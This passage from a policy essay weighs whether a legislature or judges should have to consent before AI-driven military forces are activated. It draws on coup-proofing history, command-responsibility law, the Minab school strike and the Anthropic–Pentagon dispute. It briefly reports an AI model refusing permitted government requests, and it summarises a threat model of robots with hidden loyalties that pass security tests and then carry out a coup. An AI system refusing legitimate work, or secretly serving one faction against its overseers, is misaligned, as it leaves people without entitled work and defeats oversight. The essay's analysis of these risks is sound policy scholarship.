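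The counterweight can become a threat to the regime it protects. Hafez al-Asad's brother Rifaat commanded the Defense Companies, which protected the Syrian regime. When Asad fell ill in late 1983, he began to suspect that Rifaat wanted his job. Rifaat had the largest force in Damascus, and Asad had to bring in other troops to face it. The standoff lasted more than a month in early 1984, until the brothers met and Rifaat backed down.

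Counterweights can also be in the wrong place. Powell (2017) argues that they do the most harm when a ruler is too afraid of a coup to send them away from the capital, which gives rebels elsewhere an opportunity. *Capital gains* (2026) examines how counterbalancing affects the fighting power of government troops at different distances from the capital. A consent rule could avoid the problem Powell describes. If the legislators in the depot example release the robots only for the border region, the head of government cannot keep them around the palace while the enemy advances.

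### How far the findings carry over

Researchers often measure how divided a country's ground forces are by calculating an "effective number" of forces:

1 ÷ (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + …)

The score is 1 ÷ Σ*s*², where each *s* is one force's share of the troops. An army of 90,000 with a rival guard of 10,000 scores 1 ÷ (0.9² + 0.1²), or about 1.22, and two equal forces score 2. Adding a committee of legislators or a panel of judges leaves the score unchanged, because neither has any troops. Studies that use this measure therefore provide no direct evidence about a consent rule. They are much more relevant to the alternative of dividing an AI force among several commanders, which would raise the score and could make it harder for the parts to fight together.

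Consent rules also differ from coup-proofing in purpose. Saddam weakened the army to protect himself and could stop whenever he thought Iran was the greater danger, whereas a consent rule restrains the leader, who may well want to escape it by coup-proofing. Nouri al-Maliki, an elected prime minister of Iraq, divided and politicised the security forces, and people later blamed him for their collapse against the Islamic State, according to Hamilton College's *De Bruin Publishes Article on Coup Prevention in Iraq*. Iraq's constitution required parliament to approve division commanders, but Maliki avoided the votes by appointing officers in an acting capacity. Enforcing that requirement would have made his coup-proofing harder.

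Some of the harm also depends on soldiers being human. A robot does not lose initiative because its commander fears arrest, and it does not resent a rival unit. But the officers who direct it can still be badly trained or afraid to report problems, and robots that cannot exchange data, for whatever reason, will coordinate badly. De Bruin's main finding is also less reassuring for AI forces, because robots will not resist a coup unless someone has designed them to.

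A consent rule can still bring in the harmful practices. The table sets each one beside a provision that would have a similar effect.

| Practice | Example | Provision to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion for loyalty | Thieu kept able officers out of senior posts | The approvers choose commanders or can block their promotion |
| Limits on training | Most South Vietnamese battalions did none in early 1969 | Exercises need consent |
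| Split chains of command | Diem's palace bypassed the general staff | An approver can give orders to some units |
| Limits on communication | South Vietnam's rulers discouraged officers from talking to each other | Units may not share data without permission |
| Parallel forces | Saddam's Republican Guard | The head of government may keep a similar force that needs no consent |

Safeguards sometimes differ from coup-proofing only in degree. Confining robots to named training ranges, for example, is a mild version of what rulers do when they fear a coup. It is defensible if the force can still practise everything it needs to do in war, but the general can legitimately object if the ranges are too small for a full exercise.

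A legislature can also harm the military by blocking promotions, even when it doesn't fear a coup. The US Senate must confirm senior officers, and in 2023 Senator Tommy Tuberville held up more than 400 of them for most of the year to protest a Pentagon policy on travel for abortions. For part of that time, the Army, Navy and Marine Corps all lacked confirmed chiefs. A consent rule should therefore keep the approvers out of appointments.

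### Whether a second loyalty breeds mistrust

Defenders of unity of command can accept all these distinctions and still argue that officers will behave differently once they know someone outside the chain of command can stop the force. Officers may tell the approvers what they want to hear, or hide things from colleagues who might talk to the approvers.

The Red Army provides the best historical support for this view. It attached political commissars to its commanders, and for long periods both had to sign orders. Stalin restored this system in 1937, dropped it in 1940 and brought it back after the German invasion of 1941. He abolished it in October 1942, during the battle of Stalingrad, when he most needed his officers to win, even though he had distrusted them enough to have thousands arrested.

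Stalin's commissars, however, shared operational command. North Vietnam kept political officers even in small units but made them subordinate to the commander in combat. Talmadge acknowledges that political officers and commanders struggled for power in the early 1960s, until the war grew and the commanders prevailed. Her account suggests that an army can tolerate political oversight if the overseers stay out of battle decisions, though it may take years to settle where their authority ends.

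Secret reporting is harder to make safe. Diem's brother ran a hidden party, the Can Lao, which had so many informers on generals' staffs that some generals hesitated to plan real operations with their staffs. The approvers of an AI force could instead openly appoint an inspector to check the lock, the software's boundaries and the number of active robots, but not to report on officers' private opinions. Officers would know what the inspector was looking for, and the general would have less reason to suspect the staff.

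Officers in a democracy normally have more than one loyalty. American officers swear an oath to the Constitution, and senators routinely ask nominees for senior commands to promise to give their personal views even if these differ from the administration's. This may cause some friction with presidents, but it has not produced anything like the paralysis of Diem's army. The example is more reassuring about open testimony to a legislature than about a legislature that can refuse to activate a force.

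### What would count as direct evidence

War games could test part of the objection fairly cheaply. Researchers could give military staffs the same invasion scenario and randomly assign some of them to need a panel's consent before activating the robots. They could compare how long activation took, how much territory the defenders lost and how often they missed an opportunity. If activation times have a standard deviation of two hours, thirty games under each rule would give the researchers about an 80 percent chance of detecting an average difference of an hour and a half. Some games should include an unlawful order, so that the researchers can also measure what the panel prevents.

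A two-day wargame cannot show whether officers come to distrust each other over ten years. To study this, researchers could compare democracies that require legislative approval of deployments, as Germany does, with democracies that do not. They could measure how many days units train, how quickly officers are promoted, how units score in NATO evaluations, and how willing officers are to report bad news. These would be better measures than win rates, because democracies fight few wars against other states and often fight them in coalitions.

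Countries that have changed their rules would be especially useful to study. Spain began to require parliamentary approval for most missions abroad in 2005, so researchers could compare its forces before and after that year with those of similar countries whose rules stayed the same. They would need to account for governments proposing only safe missions to avoid a difficult vote, which could make the forces look more successful than they are. Comparing units from several countries on the same mission would reduce that problem. The objection currently lacks evidence, but it would gain support if the units whose deployment required a vote trained less, promoted worse officers or shared less information.

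## Deciding who would answer for a shared decision

Even if shared authorization did not reduce a force's speed or training, it could leave the public unable to tell whom to blame when the force killed the wrong people. Officers base this objection on a rule they learn early, that a commander can delegate authority but not responsibility. A general may let a colonel choose the targets, and the colonel may let a captain give the order to fire, but the general still answers for what the captain does. An investigator can trace a shot up the chain of command to whoever should have prevented it.

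A second approver is outside that chain. Suppose the robots in the depot example destroy a village. The general can point out that the committee agreed to release them, and the legislators can reply that they relied on the general's briefing. Each legislator can add that the vote would have passed anyway, and all of these claims may be true. Sharing the decision can also make both sides less careful beforehand, because each may rely on the other's precautions, as Short and Kimmel did at Pearl Harbor.

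The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands" in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. He argued that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. He rejected putting all the blame on whoever holds the top post, since that person may have known nothing about the decision. He also rejected blaming the whole group, because that treats the clerk who protested the same as the minister who insisted. Thompson preferred to judge each official separately, by asking whether that person contributed to the outcome and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them. Two officials can then both be fully responsible, because blaming one does not reduce the blame due to the other.

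The objector is right that adding approvers involves more people in the decision. But Thompson was describing the problem of many hands in government generally, including departments with a single head, so putting one person in charge does not solve it.

### Command responsibility in law

Criminal courts can convict senior officers for crimes they did not order. The modern doctrine of command responsibility began with the trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who took command of Japan's army in the Philippines in October 1944. Japanese forces murdered many thousands of civilians there, especially in Manila in February 1945. An American military commission convicted Yamashita that December of failing to control his troops and sentenced him to death. The charge did not allege that he had ordered the killings or known about them.

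Yamashita's defence rested partly on divided command. Naval troops did much of the killing in Manila, and his lawyers argued that the navy had placed them under him only for fighting on land, without giving him power to discipline them. American attacks had also wrecked his communications. The US Supreme Court refused to intervene in February 1946, and the army hanged him later that month. Chief Justice Harlan Stone wrote that a commander must take the measures within his power to protect civilians and prisoners. Justice Frank Murphy, one of two dissenters, objected that American forces had done everything possible to destroy Yamashita's control over his troops and were now condemning him for losing it.

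Later law requires prosecutors to prove more. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, they must show that a military commander had effective control over the forces that committed the crimes. Judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took effective control to mean the practical ability to prevent or punish crimes, whatever a person's title. Prosecutors must also show that the commander knew about the crimes, or should have known in the circumstances, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent them or have them investigated. Finally, they must show that the crimes resulted from the commander's failure to exercise proper control.

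Civilian superiors are harder to convict because the court must find more than carelessness. They must have known of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

Jean-Pierre Bemba's case shows how a second authority can complicate a prosecution. Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, sent troops into the Central African Republic in 2002 to help its president, where they murdered and raped civilians. He argued that the Central African authorities had commanded them. The International Criminal Court's trial judges found that he had kept effective control, and convicted him in 2016. Two years later the appeal judges acquitted him by three votes to two, partly because the trial judges had paid too little attention to what a commander could realistically do from another country. Cases like Bemba's and Yamashita's support the objection when a proposal divides operational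 command, because each commander can argue that the other had control.

### Whether someone who only consents could be liable

The three judges in the patrol-boat example would almost never meet the test of effective control, because they cannot order a boat to stop, discipline a sailor or start a prosecution. The parliamentary commissioner faces a greater risk of liability, since she removes targets and can freeze drones from her console. A prosecutor could argue that she was effectively acting as a military commander, which is enough under Article 28.

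Approvers could still be guilty as accomplices. If the head of government told the judges that the boats would sink refugees and the judges signed anyway, they would knowingly help someone commit a crime. The Rome Statute requires that an accomplice act for the purpose of making the crime easier, while some other courts have required only knowledge. Being a member of parliament is no defence before the International Criminal Court, but national law can be more protective. The US Constitution, for example, shields members of Congress from prosecution for their votes.

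Most approvers who made a bad decision in good faith would therefore never face a court. An objector can fairly complain that nine people could release an army without any of them risking prison. But legislators rarely face trial for deciding to go to war either, and voters can still punish them. Congress authorized the invasion of Iraq by recorded vote in October 2002, and Hillary Clinton's vote in favor probably contributed to her losing the Democratic presidential nomination in 2008.

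Elections do less to hold other kinds of approvers accountable. Voters often cannot remove judges, and officials whom the president can dismiss answer to the person they are supposed to check. A law that relies on judges for approval should at least require them to give written reasons, so that other people can criticise their reasoning.

Supporters of a second consent can also separate responsibility for authorizing a force from responsibility for using it. The legislators would answer for the decision to release the robots, the evidence behind it and the limits placed on it, while the general would answer for how the robots fought. A statute could add that the committee's consent is no defence for a commander who breaks the laws of war.

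A record of each consent would settle many of the remaining disputes. It should contain the general's request, the evidence the committee saw, the limits it set and how each member voted. The legislators could then prove that the general had hidden something from them, and could not deny any warning they had received. Some of this would have to stay secret during a war, so the law should set a date for publication. Otherwise the government could keep the record closed for as long as it was embarrassing.

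### The school in Minab

The United States began its war with Iran under a single chain of command, from President Trump through Defense Secretary Hegseth to Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command. On the first day, 28 February 2026, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. Iranian officials put the death toll at 175, according to Stars and Stripes (2026).

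The school stood beside an Iranian naval base that American forces were attacking. In March, the New York Times (2026) reported that a military investigation had preliminarily found the United States responsible, and published evidence from satellite images and videos that supported this finding. One video showed a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base. An American official later told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck. According to Airwars, the American government had not officially admitted harming civilians there by June, although it said that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base.

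Press reports give a fairly detailed account of the cause. Twenty-five senators summarised them, with the caveat "if accurate", in a July letter to Hegseth and Cooper (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026). As early as 2019, an analyst had reportedly noted that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school, but entered this in a digital tool that wasn't connected to the database that supplied the targets. Others reviewed the site several times in later years, but nobody updated the database. People preparing the strikes also reportedly ignored warnings that the information was old, for the sake of "expediency".

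How much AI contributed is still disputed. Officials told the Times that the strike probably resulted from an ordinary human error, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that early speculation about AI was wrong. But in September, International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike That Killed 123 Iranian Schoolchildren* (2026) reported that an unreleased Pentagon review listed reliance on Palantir's AI system among the causes, along with outdated intelligence and cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm. These accounts may be compatible, since some people could have left a wrong entry in a database and others could have trusted it too readily when software presented it as a target.

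The cuts are less disputed. The Intercept (2026) reported that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025. Officials said the remaining staff were not allowed to investigate major incidents such as Minab.

The Pentagon gave the inquiry to a general from outside Central Command, whom it has not named. Lawmakers say this officer submitted a first version in April and Central Command has held it ever since, according to a CNN report republished by Egypt Independent. In May Cooper told a House committee that the investigation was nearly over and promised an unclassified version. An American official explained the delay to CNN by saying that the failures went back years and involved "multiple layers of potential missteps". By 26 November, almost nine months after the strike, the Pentagon had not released the findings, according to O'Connor.

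Defenders of unity of command can reply that the chain of command worked, because everyone knows Cooper commanded the operation, and that the Pentagon is just unwilling to explain what went wrong. That is reasonable, but it implies that a single chain produces an answer only if someone outside it can demand one. The official's "multiple layers" are also an example of Thompson's problem of many hands, which arose here without a second approver.

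It is not clear that anyone committed a crime. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require. But a commander who sincerely mistakes a school for a naval building has not deliberately attacked civilians. If no subordinate committed a crime, no superior can be guilty under command responsibility. That would leave discipline, dismissal and publicity as remedies, all of which depend on someone finding out what happened.

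A second approver who looked at the same database would probably have made the same mistake, but might have been better able to get the findings afterwards. The senators asked for the report by 20 July but had no easy way to enforce the deadline. A committee that had to renew its consent every fourteen days could have refused until it had read the report. Refusing during a war might endanger troops who had nothing to do with Minab, so a better law would require a named official to produce a report on any such strike within a fixed number of days.

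### Commanders who cannot check the machine

An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion site, describes an officer who receives a strike recommendation from an ally's AI model at 2:47 in the morning, with a confidence score of 0.94. The officer has ninety seconds to decide, thirty of which go to the legal adviser. The article objects that this officer bears command responsibility for recommendations that commanders "neither built nor reviewed, and cannot fully audit".

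Having a single commander may not guarantee accountability. Command responsibility depends on what the commander knew or should have known, and a court may struggle to decide what an officer should have known about a model that an ally trained on secret data. Punishing the officer anyway would satisfy the rule that responsibility stays with the commander, but it might do little to prevent the next mistake. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

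Fully autonomous weapons create a further difficulty, because the doctrine of command responsibility makes commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes, and a robot cannot commit a crime. If a robot attacks a hospital that nobody meant it to attack, prosecutors cannot use the doctrine to hold a commander liable for the robot's act. They have to look at what people did beforehand, such as activating a weapon they knew could not recognise hospitals.

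AI is just as much a problem for supporters of a second consent, because a legislator or judge is even less able than the officer to audit a model. The second consent may therefore do little except give the commander someone else to blame.

The most useful remedies therefore give people something to check. *The Cove* suggests that the operator read out the model's name, its confidence score and the source of its data before the commander decides, and that the unit keep a record. It also proposes a "second pair of eyes" for AI-recommended strikes above a set level of risk, with a limit on the delay. The second officer would presumably belong to the armed forces, so the proposal is not a precedent for requiring a legislature's consent. But it does show that soldiers can want a second authority for some strikes without thinking it destroys responsibility.

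In July, three members of the US House of Representatives, from both parties, proposed a bill that would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for the first five years, Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reported. The bill would add a second source of information instead of a second person. In Minab, a recent photograph of the playground might have done more good than a second person's approval.

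The management professor Michael Santoro argues in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that everyone involved is accountable, including the engineers who design a system and the officials who buy it, but that accountability means something different for each of them. An engineer who followed sound procedures and made an honest mistake should not face the same consequences as one who ignored a known fault. Military law already distinguishes mistakes from negligence and deliberate wrongdoing, and Santoro wants to extend those distinctions to the new jobs. His argument weakens the claim that responsibility must rest on one person, though investigators still need to find out who did what.

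### Senator Schiff's named commander

Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, would make someone answerable for the use of force without adding a second approver. Under the bill, which he introduced in the U.S. Senate on 8 June, the defense secretary would have to ensure that a "designated commander" is identified as accountable for each engagement or class of engagements that involves an autonomous or AI-assisted weapon, however much AI contributed to the choice of target. That commander would have "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force".

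The bill supports unity of command. It would require the same clear chain of command for operations with these weapons as for operations without them. Each weapon would have to keep to a set area, period and group of targets, and would need the designated commander's review before expanding them. Each weapon would also have to record the data behind each target, the system's decision logic and its operators' actions, in enough detail for investigators to review the strike later. The bill would write into law a review by three senior officials much like the one in Directive 3000.09, but nobody outside the chain of command would have to consent to the weapons' use.

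Schiff's record-keeping rule would help under any system of command, but his definition of the designated commander is weaker. The bill defines this person as the highest-ranking commissioned officer with "operational or administrative command authority" over the weapon. That could be a four-star officer, who would be the designated commander for every strike in a campaign, including more than a thousand on a day like the first in Iran. No one can exercise real judgment over so many strikes, and the bill's phrase "class of engagements" would let the Pentagon cover them with a few designations. The definition may also be ambiguous if the new Autonomous Warfare Command administers the drones while a regional commander of equal rank directs them.

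Neither the president nor the defense secretary is a commissioned officer, which is a more serious gap for anyone worried about a coup. If a president ordered robots into the capital, the law would hold the officer who passed on the order accountable. That might give the officer a strong reason to refuse. But a named commander can only answer afterwards, to courts and legislators who might no longer be free to ask questions if the coup succeeded. Requiring a second consent is meant to prevent the order from taking effect.

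The bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee. According to The Debrief's *We Must Act Now* (2026), it could pass on its own or as part of the annual defence bill, and it competes with proposals from Senators Elissa Slotkin and Kirsten Gillibrand.

### One unlawful strike, inside and outside the limits

Suppose the neighbour in the depot example invades. The legislators release the robots for fourteen days to attack the invading army's vehicles within fifty kilometres of the border. On the third day, scouts tell a colonel that a column thirty kilometres from the border consists of clearly marked ambulances carrying wounded soldiers. He orders the robots to attack it anyway.

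The ambulances belong to the invading army and are inside the permitted area, so the attack is within the authorization. It is still a war crime, because the Geneva Conventions protect medical vehicles and the committee could not lawfully have permitted an attack on them.

Now suppose the ambulances are sixty kilometres from the border. The colonel has a technician widen the boundary in the software and then gives the same order.

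| Person | Strike within the limits | Strike outside the limits |
|---|---|---|
| The colonel | Answers for the war crime | Answers for the war crime and for breaking the limit |
| The general | Liable if she knew or should have known and failed to prevent or punish the crime | The same, and must explain how a colonel could change the boundary |
| The technician | No part in the strike | Answers for changing the boundary, and perhaps as an accomplice if he knew why |
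| The legislators | Answer to voters for releasing the robots and for the limits they chose | The same, but can show that they had forbidden any attack there |
| The official who checks the boundary | No part in the strike | Answers for whether the check was careful enough |

The committee's consent does not protect the colonel or the general in either case. The legislators still have to answer questions about their own decision, even though the colonel committed a crime. Voters should know if the legislators released the robots after their technical adviser warned them that officers could easily change the boundary.

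The result changes if the vehicles sixty kilometres away are tanks. The laws of war permit attacking them, so no one could be liable for a war crime. But the colonel has still used the force where the legislature had forbidden it, much as Captain Little seized a ship that Congress had not allowed him to seize. Without the authorization's limit, the colonel would have done nothing wrong.

Responsibility is hardest to assign after an accident. Suppose the colonel orders an attack on tanks inside the zone, and the robots mistake the ambulances for tanks because mud covers their markings. If nobody had reason to expect this, there may be nobody guilty of a crime, whether there was one authority or two. Investigators would have to ask who tested the software on dirty vehicles, who read the results, and whether the general passed them on to the committee before it voted.

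## Asking who holds the second approval

A second approver might be a judge, a committee of legislators, another general or even a company, and the unity of command objection is much stronger against some of these than others. Commanders have always depended on an informal second approval, because their soldiers can refuse an order.

### Soldiers

Unity of command settles who gives orders but does not guarantee that anyone will carry them out. A general who wants tanks in the capital needs crews to drive them, mechanics to keep them running and officers to pass on the order. Under US military law, soldiers may presume that an order is lawful, but following orders is no defence if the order was plainly criminal. Lieutenant William Calley argued that he had been following orders when he killed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, but a court martial convicted him.

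A massacre in Israel in 1956 shows how much can depend on individual soldiers. A border police commander told his officers to shoot anyone who broke a new curfew, including villagers returning from work who had not heard about it. At Kafr Qasim, one platoon killed nearly fifty people. Officers in neighbouring villages had the same order, but most let people go home. If robots running the same software had guarded all the villages, they would probably have acted the same way in each.

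In Forethought's paper on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI forces would free a leader from this dependence on soldiers. If AI also replaced civil servants and other workers, strikes and civil disobedience would be much less effective. They also warn that robots with secret loyalties could pass every security test and then carry out a coup for someone else once the army has deployed them. They think the heads of AI companies are most likely to arrange this. A consent rule would offer little protection, because whoever tampered with the robots could also have tampered with the lock that enforces the rule.

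In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, similarly warns that a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that trained professionals would be more likely to object to. He concedes that such an army sounds like science fiction today. Among other measures, he suggests that judges or a legal review panel should hold an "off switch".

However, refusal has often failed. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded China's 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. His superiors replaced him, a court martial sent him to prison, and his former troops took part in the killings that June. But two years later, officers of a Soviet special forces unit refused to storm the Russian parliament during a coup, and the coup soon collapsed. A leader can usually replace one unwilling general, so refusal works best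 when many people refuse at once.

Sceptics can also reply that automated forces will still need many people. The robots in the depot example need technicians to charge and arm them, staff officers to load the maps and engineers to run the network. Lawyers may review the orders. Any of these people could refuse, but there would be far fewer of them than in an army of soldiers, and some would know too little to object. A technician who charges a robot, for example, may not know where it is going. A strike by the maintenance staff might also take days to affect robots already in the streets, whereas a soldier can refuse at the moment of firing.

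Leaders can also replace the staff. In February 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force and said he did not want military lawyers to be roadblocks to the commander in chief's orders.

A consent rule would be a broader check than the one it replaces. Soldiers must refuse only clearly unlawful orders, while the nine legislators could refuse a lawful request they thought unwise. An officer can therefore consistently accept the soldier's duty to refuse and reject the committee's veto. The closest substitute for the soldiers would be an approver who decides only whether the legal conditions for using the force are met, as Justice Wilson did during the Whiskey Rebellion.

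### Anthropic's two limits

Hegseth made the objection to a second approver most forcefully in 2026, against Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's AI model, Claude, since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop every limit and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two prohibitions.

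Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also thought existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth called these concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would either declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain or, treating Claude as essential, use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply it without the limits.

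Anthropic refused. Amodei wrote in a public statement on 26 February that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He also told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with Anthropic.

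The evidence in court gave little support to the charge that Anthropic had a veto. Its limits existed only in its contracts. The company could not see how the military used Claude, or alter or shut down a model after delivering it. A Pentagon memo claimed that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain", but the judge, Rita Lin, found no evidence that the company had sought any restriction beyond its usage policies.

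Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the memo, later explained what he had meant. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. If that is accurate, the objection has some force. With a fixed ban, a commander knows in advance what the software may not do, but an executive who can grant exceptions by telephone has a say in how the battle is fought. Anthropic may have offered exceptions to be flexible, but a ban without them would have interfered less with command.

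The government's better argument was about depending on a supplier. At a hearing in May, its lawyer warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic's lawyer replied that if the Pentagon did not trust the model, it could choose not to buy it. A model can also refuse a task without anyone at the company intervening. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which should have had a version suited to its work. A similar refusal in battle could be disastrous, but the Pentagon tests each new Claude model before using it and could check for such refusals.

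Others objected that a company has no right to set such limits. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that operational control belonged to the commander in chief and not to a technology company, MeriTalk reported. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that a company cannot embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Thayer wanted the people most accountable to the public to set the terms of war. Voters cannot remove Anthropic's directors, so accountability is a good reason to deny a company a veto and to give one to an elected legislature.

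Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws. On 27 August Judge Lin, in San Francisco, struck down one designation, along with the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. She ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, though she accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. The majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

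On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Together, the rulings shut Anthropic out of military contracts but let it sell to civilian agencies and let defence contractors use Claude for non-military work. Some former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic, though they could oppose the designation without supporting the company's limits.

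Relations have been less hostile than the litigation suggests. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April Amodei had what Anthropic called productive talks at the White House about Mythos, a newer model, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using the model.

The dispute also shows that a supplier's contract is a weak safeguard against a coup. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. A leader who can switch suppliers does not need any one supplier's consent, much as the Chinese leadership did not need General Xu's. Forethought's researchers recommend that developers put rules against helping with coups into government contracts, and they think technical enforcement would make such rules harder for a leader to remove. But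 a company that could enforce its terms on a deployed weapon really would have the veto that Hegseth described.

### The June 2026 memorandum

On 5 June Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which extended much of the Pentagon's position to all national security agencies. The memorandum attributes public trust in the military to "an unbroken chain of command and accountability" that runs from "our democratic process" through civilian and military leaders to the troops. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, although they may grant waivers of up to a year.

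The ban covers companies and adversaries, not Congress or the courts, and the memorandum does not name either institution. Trump told agencies to carry it out "consistent with applicable law", so a valid statute requiring a second consent would prevail over it.

An opponent of shared authorization could still use the memorandum's reasoning. The memorandum promises troops "full confidence" that their AI tools will be available when needed, and a robot that legislators have locked is as unavailable as one that a company has switched off. The memorandum also defines the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals", which does not obviously allow for a committee.

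But under the same definition, these individuals exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". If a statute requires the legislature's consent to activate the force, activating it without that consent is unlawful, and troops have no claim to a tool that works without it. The description of a chain that begins with the democratic process also fits a legislature much better than a software company.

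The memorandum could cause a practical problem if a contractor built or operated the lock. Agencies might then say that a company could disable the weapons, even if the company acted only on the legislature's instructions. A law could avoid this by giving only public officials access to the codes.

In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, a former National Security Agency official, points out that the memorandum does not settle whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress decides what military AI may do. He thinks Congress should. In a separate assessment in the same piece, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change in the memorandum's emphasis on human accountability, which President Biden's policy also emphasized. He doubts that this White House will respect the limits Congress sets, and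 argues that accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect other institutions.

### The revision of Directive 3000.09

Trump also gave Hegseth ninety days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The new version must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid revision and asked what would protect American troops and allies if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or restricted commanders' ability to exercise human judgment.

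According to Just Security, the update was still pending in late July. No revised text had become public by early December, three months after the deadline, so anyone judging a proposal still has to work from the 2023 version.

When a revision appears, the phrase about respecting the chain of command will need careful reading. It could mean that a weapon accepts orders only from properly authorised officers, which would make theft and hacking harder, or that it obeys any order from the top, including an unlawful one. Forethought's scenario, in which developers trained robots to follow both the law and the head of state, depends on the same ambiguity.

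Congress could limit how far Hegseth can change the policy. Liang reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence bill would write the existing review into law, so the Pentagon could no longer drop it by issuing a new directive. The bill would also require that operators be able to intervene or shut a weapon down, and that failures and near misses be recorded centrally. But the Pentagon's testing office, which would have to check that the weapons work in realistic conditions, faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. None of these provisions would give anyone outside the Pentagon the power to grant or refuse consent.

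### Legislators, judges and senior officers

Giving the second approval to a public official avoids the charge that a private company is running the war, but each kind of official has weaknesses in that role.

| | Legislators | Judges | Senior officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | High, because voters elect them | High on legal questions, low on whether a war is wise | Low if they overrule an elected leader |
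| Expertise | Uneven | High in law, usually low in military matters | High |
| Secrecy | Hardest to keep | Good | Good |
| Speed | Slow, unless a small group is on call | Hours, if a judge is on call | Minutes |
| Independence from the leader | Depends on party | Good where the leader cannot remove them | Poor where the leader can dismiss them |

The usual objection to giving legislators the second approval is that they might not keep the operation secret. Trump did not tell Congress in advance about the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and said afterwards that Congress tends to leak. US law already lets the president inform only eight congressional leaders about the most sensitive covert operations. A consent rule could use a group of about that size, but it would go further than current law, which does not require the leaders' permission.

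Party loyalty is harder to deal with. Suppose the head of government's party holds five of the nine seats on the depot committee. If five votes are enough, the party can release the robots on its own. If the law requires six, at least one opposition member must also agree. The opposition could then block a request only if all four of its members refused, so a single stubborn opponent could not leave the border undefended. A higher threshold would make the committee more independent but would also let a smaller group obstruct a justified request.

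Judges are less likely to depend on a leader's party, and they already handle secret requests at short notice. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves surveillance of suspected spies and terrorists, has eleven judges, whom the chief justice selects from the federal courts. In an emergency, the attorney general can start surveillance before applying to the court, but must apply within seven days. A rule for AI forces could copy this arrangement for repelling an invasion, but not for operations in the capital, where a coup could be over long before the seven days ended.

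The surveillance court usually hears only the government's side, which makes it easy to mislead. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign. A judge who had to certify that a foreign army was attacking could be misled in the same way. The law should give the judge a source of information outside the government, or a lawyer whose job is to argue against the request.

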